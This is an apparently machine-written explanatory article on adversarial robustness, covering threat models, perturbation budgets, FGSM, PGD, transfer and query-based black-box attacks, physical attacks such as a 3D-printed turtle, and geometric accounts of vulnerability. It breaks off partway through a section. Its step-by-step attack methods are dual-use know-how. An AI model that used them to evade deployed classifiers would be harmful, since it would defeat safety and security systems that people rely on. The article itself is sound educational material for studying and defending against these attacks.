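# Adversarial robustness: why accurate learned systems fail under small or unfamiliar changes to their inputs

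## What does it mean for a learned predictor to be robust?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. The best-known failures come from image recognition. A model labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the model returns a wrong label, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such inputs as the product of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Spam filters and malware detectors have the same weakness.

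Accuracy can also drop without an attacker when the conditions of use differ from those of training, and robustness can mean resisting this drop. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this sense when it defines reliability as the capacity to work accurately, consistently and robustly, especially when the data shift.

### Classifiers and the data behind them

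A classifier is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns one label from a fixed list. For a colour image, *x* is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). According to *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, engineers build *f* by choosing a statistical model with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a learning algorithm that adjusts them as labelled examples come in. These examples make up the training set.

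The training algorithm measures error with a loss, written *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*), where *y* is the true label. The loss is small when the model gives the true label a high score and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient so that the loss falls. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to change the image to make the error worse.

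After training, engineers run the model on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. Accuracy on the test set is a fair estimate of accuracy in use only if the training examples, test examples and future inputs are all independent draws from one probability distribution. This is called the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed". In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that it treats the process that generates the data as independent of the people who analyse them. This independence fails when spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter.

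### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

The claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a defence's claim of robustness is not scientific without one, because either no experiment could contradict it or a trivial one could. An attacker without limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, or flip bits in the network's stored weights, and the resulting error would reveal nothing about the classifier.

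Some attack goals are harder to achieve than others. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Sometimes the attacker wants only one kind of error. For example, someone who writes malware wants a detector to pass it as harmless and has no interest in having harmless programs flagged. Attacks also differ in timing. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, separates poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training, from evasion, in which the attacker alters inputs to a finished model. Adversarial examples are used for evasion.

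A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals, though many black-box threat models let the attacker query the model and read its answers. Biggio and Roli (2017) observe in *Wild Patterns* that even a black-box attacker has partial knowledge, since anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and anyone who knows its task has a good idea of its training data. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker by default, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse need not be true.

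Success rates obtained under different threat models are therefore not comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, gives the example of a visible patch that degrades a robot's performance and a hidden trigger planted during training. The success rates of these two attacks measure different risks.

### The perturbation budget

Most work on images limits the attacker by size. Write δ for the change, so that the altered input is *x* + δ. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest δ that the threat model permits, and "largest" needs a way of measuring length, called a norm. Two norms account for most of the literature:

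$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm on the left is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm on the right is the straight-line distance, which combines the changes to all the numbers.

A common budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker change every red, green and blue value by up to 8 steps, so a value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. All the values can change at once, each in its own direction, as long as each stays between 0 and 255.

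The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. Moving every number by 8 steps changes the image by 0.031 in L-infinity and about 1.74 in L2. Moving only one number by 200 steps changes it by 0.78 in both. The first change is far smaller in L-infinity but more than twice as large in L2, so a guarantee in one norm may not carry over to the other at the same ε.

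*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that changes are limited so that the altered input remains valid, with pixel values inside their bounds, and so that the change escapes notice. Whether the usual limit of 8/255 is small enough to escape notice is open to dispute. It is the most commonly reported setting on *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard that tests defended image classifiers with a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) concludes that the benchmark is largely unsuitable. In its experiments, even simple detection algorithms caught AutoAttack's images almost perfectly at this strength, which makes the limit unrealistically generous.

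A more basic objection is that real attackers do not keep their changes within a norm limit. A malware author can add a megabyte of junk to a program as long as it still works. Carlini and colleagues accept this and defend norm limits on narrower grounds. They argue that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to realistic ones, but that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. If they are right, a bad score on a norm-limited test is much more informative than a good one.

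### Two accuracies

Take a test set of *n* labelled images, and let **1**[…] stand for 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly:

$$\text{standard accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget:

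$$\text{robust accuracy}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \;\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\,[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i]$$

Robust accuracy is a worst-case quantity because it takes the minimum over the permitted δ for each image. An image counts as 0 if any permitted δ produces a wrong label, even if millions of others don't change the label. Since δ = 0 is always permitted, robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy.

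Suppose a model classifies 9,400 of 10,000 test images correctly. An attacker then alters each image within the budget, and the model still classifies 7,500 correctly. Standard accuracy is 94%, and measured robust accuracy is 75%. Of the 2,500 errors under attack, 600 are images the model already had wrong, and the attack caused the other 1,900. Some authors would report the same experiment as an attack success rate of about 20%, which is 1,900 out of the 9,400 images classified correctly before the attack, whereas the 75% is a share of all 10,000.

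The measured robust accuracy of 75% is an upper bound, because the attack may have missed permitted changes that would cause errors. The model's true robust accuracy could be 40%, for example. Carlini and colleagues note that computing it exactly is usually intractable, because that means searching every permitted change around every image.

The same worst case also appears in terms of the loss, as the average over the data of the highest loss that an attacker can reach within the budget:

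$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

This form is more useful for training because the loss changes smoothly, unlike a count of errors. A third convention sets no budget and instead measures the distance from each image to the nearest misclassified input. Robust accuracy at ε is then the share of images for which that distance is greater than ε. Biggio and Roli prefer to plot accuracy against increasing ε rather than report it at a single value. They sketch two hypothetical classifiers, where the one that is more accurate at ε = 0 is less accurate under strong attacks, a first hint that making a classifier more robust may lower its standard accuracy.

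### Chosen and unchosen change

Random testing measures the average case. Adding noise to a few thousand images and counting the errors gives a decent estimate of how often that sort of noise does harm, but the worst case can be very far from that estimate. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a small network on handwritten digits that got 1.64% of test digits wrong. They then searched for the smallest harmful change to each training image. Changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. On the same network, random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. Harmful changes exist around every image, but they are so rare that random noise hardly ever produces them.

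Spam filters showed the same gap under cruder changes. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu made 1,000 versions of one short spam message by adding random words. When they added 100 words from a dictionary, the filter SpamBayes passed none of the versions as legitimate mail, though it classified most of them as unsure. When the 100 words came from a list of common English words, it passed 943. That list was only an educated guess at what legitimate mail contains. The result also depended on the filter, since a second one, CRM114, let nothing through under either attack.

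Worst-case analysis is useful even without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have slightly under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, so they would almost certainly not distinguish this system from one that never fails. If a capable adversary searches hard for a failure and finds none, that is much better evidence that the system will not fail by chance.

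A change that nobody chose is called distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Textbooks usually distinguish three kinds, according to which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes.

- In **covariate shift** the inputs change, but the right label for any given input stays the same. An example is a model that learned cats and dogs from daytime photographs and then has to label pictures from a night camera. In symbols, *P*(*x*) changes and *P*(*y* | *x*) does not.
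- In **label shift** the classes become more or less common, but each class looks as it did before. Flu produces the same cough in January as in July, yet a patient with that cough is much more likely to have flu in January. Here *P*(*y*) changes and *P*(*x* | *y*) does not.
- In **concept shift** the right label for the same input changes, so *P*(*y* | *x*) itself moves. A rent that counted as expensive twenty years ago may count as a bargain now.

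Some shifts do no damage. CSET expects a deep network that learned to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures to cope with similar pictures in colour. Other shifts leave the model with no correct answer, as when the same classifier is shown a fish. Real changes also tend to combine several kinds of shift. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, an early description of the problem mail providers faced, notes that the products and scams in spam go in and out of fashion. When a product comes into fashion, spam gains new vocabulary, and a previously neutral word becomes evidence of spam.

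An attacker differs from other sources of shift because the attacker's changes depend on the classifier. A spammer looks for whatever the current filter handles badly, and looks again after every update, whereas fog does not get thicker because a camera has trouble with it. Dalvi and colleagues explain that methods for tracking a drifting distribution are not enough, because they let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier.

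### From spam filters to image classifiers

People fooled recognition systems before anyone had a theory of it. Biggio and Roli cite early work in which researchers made fake fingerprints from plastic-like materials to deceive biometric readers. They date the first adversarial examples against learned classifiers to 2004, in spam filtering. That year the programmer John Graham-Cumming probed one filter until he found individual words that would get a spam message marked as legitimate.

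Dalvi and colleagues modeled the contest between spammer and filter as a formal game in the same year. Their filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word separately. One of their two test collections held 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer could only add words, up to 20 per message. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spams before the attack and all of them after it. It missed 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. A second filter, which assumed that the spammer would play the best available strategy, missed only 93 under the word-adding attack. This result depended on each side knowing the other's costs, which Dalvi and colleagues thought unlikely in practice.

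These early targets were mostly linear. Their score was a weighted sum of features, so an attacker could target the features with the largest weights. For some years it seemed plausible that nonlinear models would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and succeeded with only 0.025% of the files. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert, but their attack was in effect linear and too simple for the model.

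Both men then helped overturn the idea in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, reposted in 2017). The paper's attack used the gradient of the classifier's score to decide what to change, which works on any model whose score has a usable gradient. It made a classifier mistake a handwritten "3" for a "7". The paper also tested attacks on PDF malware detectors under the realistic constraint that the attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any, since removal tends to corrupt it. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear model. An attacker who could query the trained model, but could see neither it nor its training data, did nearly as well. This attacker collected 100 other files, labelled them with the target's verdicts, trained a substitute model on them and attacked the substitute.

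Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon that year while studying what image networks had learned, rather than a security problem. They looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. For an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they minimised ‖*r*‖₂, the size of the change *r*, subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the changes to appear in the background or in the shape of the object, but the changes they found were almost invisible. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. These networks included AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, which they could make label a range of unrelated pictures as an ostrich. They called these inputs "adversarial examples". Many of them also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate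 images, so the fault could not be due to chance features of one training run.

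## How can a small change to an input reverse a prediction?

A spammer could get past an early linear filter by adding many words that each counted slightly towards legitimate mail. An attacker can make far more of these small changes to the input of an image classifier, because a photograph consists of many thousands of numbers. Changes too small to matter individually can together have a large effect on the prediction.

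### Many small changes that add up

Take a classifier that computes a score *w*·*x*, which is the sum of every input number *x*ᵢ multiplied by a weight *w*ᵢ. It answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Adding a change δ to the image adds *w*·δ to the score. If the attacker may move each number by at most ε, no single term *w*ᵢδᵢ can exceed ε|*w*ᵢ|. The attacker reaches that limit in every term at once by raising the numbers with positive weights by ε and lowering the numbers with negative weights by ε. The largest possible increase is therefore

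$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w\cdot\delta \;=\; \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

and reversing every sign gives an equally large decrease.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and each number can change by at most ε = 4/255, about 0.0157. Each change can move the score by only 0.0000157, but together they can move it by 2.36. A score of 2 in favour of "cat" becomes −0.36, and the answer changes to "dog". If the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, the probability of "cat" falls from 88% to 41%.

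If a coin toss instead decides whether each number goes up or down by 4/255, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. A sum of *n* independent terms with random signs has a typical size proportional to √*n* instead of *n*, and here the score typically moves by about 0.006. The chosen change moves it √150,528, or about 388, times as far. Both changes have the same size in L-infinity and in L2, and differ only in their pattern of signs.

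This explains why random noise caused so few errors in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments. Even noise of size 1, the full range from black to white, left 51% of the classifications correct, although the digits were hardly readable.

Goodfellow and colleagues generalize the argument. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the score can move by ε*mn*, which grows with *n* while the L-infinity size of the change stays at ε. But high dimension alone is not enough, because ε*mn* would stay the same if a model with ten times as many inputs had weights a tenth of the size.

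A linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white (ε = 0.25) raised the error rate to 99% in the worst case. A change of this size is easy to see, though people can still read the digits. Each image has only 784 pixels, so far fewer small effects add up than in a photograph.

### The fast gradient sign method

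Neural networks are not linear, but many are built from nearly linear parts. A common part is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers choose such parts because they make networks easier to train. Over a short distance, a straight-line estimate of the loss may then be good enough for an attack:

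$$L(f(x+\delta),y) \;\approx\; L(f(x),y) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(f(x),y)$$

Here ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient with respect to the pixels. It has taken the place of the weights *w*, so the best change follows from the same reasoning as before. Every number moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It is fast because it needs only one gradient, which the attacker can compute with backpropagation, the same procedure used to train the model.

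Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda. The university lecture slides *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vakanski, 2024) reproduce the result, in which GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%. The attack used ε = 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's input scale is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

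The networks typically assigned high confidence to their wrong answers. At ε = 0.25, a network for classifying handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. At ε = 0.1, a CIFAR-10 network misclassified 87.15%, with an average confidence of 96.6%.

A single-step attack has limits. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The smallest budget they tried, a change of 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale, halved the accuracy of Google's Inception v3 classifier. Raising the budget to 32 made little difference. Accuracy approached zero only near 128, when people could no longer recognise the pictures either.

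*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account's assumption that a network behaves linearly between an image and its FGSM version. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions, and its output is exactly linear within each. The paper located the borders between regions along the line connecting the two images and found many, usually more than along a line in a random direction. It concludes that the assumption is false.

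That conclusion seems too strong as a judgement of the attack. Neighbouring regions can have similar slopes, so the number of borders does not measure the error in the straight-line estimate. But it is a reason to recompute the gradient along the way. There are rival explanations to the linear one for why networks are vulnerable, and FGSM works whichever is right.

### Projected gradient descent

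Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones. Kurakin and colleagues used a simple version in 2016. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random starting point and made PGD the centre of their work on both attack and defence. The attack goes as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
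2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a number is now more than ε from its original value, set it back to the nearest permitted value. Keep it within the valid range for pixels too.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the correction in step 4, each round computes

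$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The word "descent" is a little confusing because the attack increases the loss. The term refers to minimising the negative of the loss.

In the earlier example, a colour value of 100 had a budget of 8. Suppose the step is 2, the random start puts the value at 105, and the loss rises as the value increases. The first step takes it to 107. The second would take it to 109, which is over the budget, so the correction sets it to 108. By then the other values have also changed, and the loss may now rise as this value decreases. If so, the next step takes it back to 106. FGSM can't reverse direction in this way because it takes only one step.

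Mądry and colleagues compared attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unmodified images. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM reduced this to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. Because the network was the same throughout, the ten-point drop from FGSM to twenty-step PGD reflects only a more thorough search.

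A longer search can still get stuck, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget and PGD climbs whichever is nearby. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the peaks it reached were far apart but very similar in height. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that there might be much higher, isolated peaks that PGD rarely finds. AutoAttack guards against this risk by combining several attacks.

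### Aiming at a label, or at the nearest border

The attacks so far are untargeted. On ImageNet the result can be rather dull, as Kurakin and colleagues noted, because the model may only confuse one breed of sled dog with another. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for the chosen label *l*:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),l)\big)\Big)$$

Only the label and the sign before α have changed. Kurakin and colleagues chose the label that the model considered least likely for each image, which leads to errors such as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane. This attack made the model misclassify most of the images it had previously classified correctly, even when the allowed change to each image was fairly small.

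Other attacks, like that of Szegedy and colleagues, have no budget and search for the smallest change that reverses the prediction. For a linear classifier, the size of this change is the distance from the image to the border between "cat" and "dog", where the score is 0. The L2 distance is |*w*·*x*| / ‖*w*‖₂. In the 150,528-number example, an image with a score of 2 is about 5.2 from the border. A change of that size, spread evenly, is about 3.4 steps out of 255 for each number, which is why a budget of 4 was enough.

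DeepFool, a 2015 method that Vakanski describes, extends this to networks. It approximates the borders around the image as flat, moves the image just past the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The resulting images are very close to the originals, but they lie only just past the border, which is a weakness when the attacker wants to fool a different model.

### Why an attack on one model can work on another

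An attacker who cannot see a model's parameters can attack a substitute model, usually called a surrogate, as Biggio and colleagues did with malware detectors. The attack transfers if the target also misclassifies the altered input.

Szegedy and colleagues found that changes made to fool one model often fooled others too, but at uneven rates. The smallest changes that defeated a small digit-recognition network caused errors on only 6.6% of images in a slightly larger network of the same type. A heavily constrained linear classifier needed changes more than twice as large, and these caused errors on 47% of images in that larger network. The size of the changes explains at least part of this difference, since a larger change is more likely to move an image across another model's border as well.

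Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived what else matters by applying the straight-line estimate to two models at once. The attacker moves the image a distance ε, measured in L2, along the surrogate's gradient. If θ is the angle between this gradient and the target's, then

$$\text{increase in the target's loss} \;\approx\; \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_{\text{target}}\|_2\,\cos\theta$$

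The size of the target's gradient measures how vulnerable the target is to small changes. The cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's measures how much of the attack's effect transfers to the target. It is 1 when the two models are identical, as in a white-box attack, and 0 when their gradients are at right angles.

In a space of 150,528 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/388. A surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's is a poor copy, but its gradient is still about 39 times better aligned with the target's than random noise typically is.

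Demontis and colleagues add that the surrogate's loss should change little when the surrogate is retrained on fresh data. If the loss has many peaks that move with retraining, the attack may end up at a peak that the target's loss lacks. Simpler surrogates often work better for this reason.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that separately trained models have similar gradients because networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from the same data. They made adversarial digits for a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A third model, which is much less linear because it responds only near particular points in the space of images, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would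 give 11% agreement. The linear classifier's higher agreement supports the proposal, although Goodfellow and colleagues say that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

Adversarial examples that fool one model do not always fool another. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a modified set of handwritten digits on which adversarial examples fail to transfer between linear and quadratic models. Two models can therefore be accurate and vulnerable without being vulnerable to the same changes.

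A stronger attack on the surrogate can even transfer less well to other models. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared over a hundred attack methods under the same settings, using 1,000 images and a large perturbation budget of 16/255. They made the adversarial examples on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tested them on other models, including a vision transformer, which has a very different design. The figures show the share of altered images that each model got wrong.

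| Attack made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 11.9% |
| Repeated FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 7.5% |
| Repeated FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 14.5% |
| OPS, which averages over many random alterations | 99.8% | 90.6% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the low transfer of repeated FGSM to overfitting, meaning that the attack exploits details peculiar to ResNet-50. Momentum smooths out some of those details by making each step depend partly on earlier gradients. OPS goes much further by computing gradients under many random transformations and perturbations, which keeps only the changes that work under most of them. On this evidence, keeping a model's parameters secret protects it much less than results from the older methods suggested.

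The choice of surrogate also matters. Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network with examples made on an ordinarily trained copy, and its accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.0%. Examples made on a second robust copy lowered it to 64.2%. This comparison doesn't show whether the larger drop came from the second copy's robustness or from its similarity to the target. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, studied the question across 36 models and describe robust models as "better attackers", meaning better surrogates. They recommend that evaluations also measure this side effect.

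### Queries in place of gradients

An attacker who can query the target does not need a surrogate. If the model returns its scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the loss changes. The simplest way is to query the model once with one number in the image raised slightly and once with it lowered by the same amount, then divide the difference in loss by the difference between the two values. This takes two queries for each number in the image, as *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) explains.

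A version that uses fewer queries compares each altered image with the original, so it needs one query per number in the image plus one for the original. For Inception v3, which takes larger images, *Prior Convictions* (2018) puts the total for one gradient at 268,204 queries. An attack needs many gradients. According to *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), an early attack of this kind used more than 2 million queries per ImageNet image on average.

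Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the cost by changing all the numbers at once. They drew random directions *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, measured how the probability *P* of the target label changed along each one, and averaged the directions in proportion to those changes:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[P(x+\sigma u_j)-P(x-\sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j$$

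Here σ is the small distance moved along each direction. Directions that raise the probability get a positive weight in the average, and directions that lower it get a negative weight. The result is a rough estimate of the gradient, which the attacker uses in PGD.

With ε = 0.05, about 13 steps out of 255, this targeted attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images against Inception v3. The whole attack took a median of 11,550 queries, about 4% of the number needed to compute a single exact gradient. A rough estimate is enough, as is an imperfect surrogate, because in so many dimensions even weak alignment with the true gradient is far better than chance.

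Hiding the scores forces an attacker to make more queries but does not stop the attack. Ilyas and colleagues also attacked a version of the model that returned only its top label. They started from an image that already had the target label and gradually moved it towards the original image, keeping the label unchanged. In place of a score, they used how often the label stayed the same when they added random noise. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

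The paper quotes a 2018 price for one commercial service of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the attack that uses scores would cost about $22 per image, and the attack that uses only labels about $6,500. The paper also reports a targeted attack on Google's commercial image classifier, which returned scores for only a few top labels.

### What a physical attack must survive

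All these methods assume that the attacker controls the exact numbers that reach the model, but someone who alters a real object controls only its surface. The image also depends on the camera's distance and angle, the lighting, sensor noise and errors in the printed colours. Any of these can disturb the pattern of positive and negative changes that the attack depends on.

Kurakin and colleagues found that many adversarial images still work after mild versions of these changes, even when they weren't designed to. They printed the images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to Inception v3, which still misclassified a large fraction. But they held the phone roughly straight in front of the page, in normal indoor light. Other researchers found that standard adversarial examples often stopped working when the viewpoint changed.

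Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the viewing conditions into the attack. Let *t* be one set of conditions, such as a particular angle, distance and light, drawn from a range *T*. The attacker looks for an altered object *x*′ that makes the target label *l* likely on average over that range:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(l \mid t(x'))\big]$$

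A penalty keeps *x*′ looking similar to the original. At every step, the attack samples new conditions, simulates the resulting images and averages their gradients.

They used this method to 3D-print a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it a turtle in 2. The method was less successful with a baseball designed to be labelled an espresso, which got that label in 59 photographs and the correct one in 10.

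These were white-box attacks on a known classifier. Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally requires a larger change to the object if it must work under a wider range of conditions. For example, a pattern that has to work only when the object rotates by up to 30 degrees can be fainter than one that must also work when the object shifts position and changes size.

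## Why do trained models have this weakness?

The linear argument explains how many tiny changes can add up to a wrong answer, but not why training produces a model vulnerable to them. Researchers have looked for the cause in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the patterns in training data, and the way networks store what they learn.

### Errors that are rare but always nearby

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Every data point lies on one of two 500-dimensional spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Measuring the point's distance from the centre would solve the task perfectly.

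"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Projected gradient descent (PGD) still found errors, even when it was restricted to moving a point along its own sphere, which kept the right answer the same. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error was 0.18 away on average. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

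Errors can be rare yet close to typical inputs because almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator, wherever one draws it. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a random point is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, above or below the equator. Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of the sphere, and all its errors sit in a round cap at one pole, which keeps them as far as possible from other points. To cover 1% of the surface, the cap has to reach down to about 2.33/√500, or 0.10, above the equator. A typical point is therefore about 0.1 from an error.

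No other arrangement of the errors keeps them further away on average. If μ is the error rate and *n* the number of dimensions, the average distance *d* to the nearest error is at most about

$$d \;\approx\; \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share μ of a normal distribution beyond it. To double the distance from 0.10 to 0.21, a model would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about 1 in 600,000.

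This limit applies to models of any design. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Whenever the networks made enough errors to measure, the distances to those errors were close to the limit. On this task, a model's errors can be much further away only if it makes far fewer of them.

But geometry does not force a model to make errors. One of the three designs computes a weighted sum of 500 squared coordinates, and it makes no errors if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of its weights were outside that range, yet its estimated error rate was no more than 1 in 100 billion. On a random point, the errors from weights that are too high and too low cancel out, but an attacker can move the point along the axes whose weights are wrong in the same direction, so the errors add up. When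 Gilmer and colleagues trained the same design on 50 million points, it learned a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) supports this reading. It describes a method that classifies these spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data. The method uses the distances between data points. Two random points on a sphere of radius *r* are almost always about *r*√2 apart, and a small perturbation hardly changes this distance.

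The limit also explains much less about real images. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images, with an average distance of 6.59 from an image to the nearest error. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3. Geometry would allow a model to be about five times as robust at similar accuracy, so something else must explain why ordinary training doesn't produce one.

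### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for a space closer to that of real images. Treat an image as a point in a cube, with each of its *n* numbers between 0 and 1. Take any classifier, and any class whose label it gives to at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance of ε from a point with a different label, with a probability of at least

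$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

Here *U* is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube, a measure of how concentrated the class is. It equals 1 if the images are spread evenly.

For a class of pure random noise, *U* is 1, and setting ε to 1 gives a probability of 99.97%. A change of 1 is small in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, where the cube measures about 55 from corner to corner.

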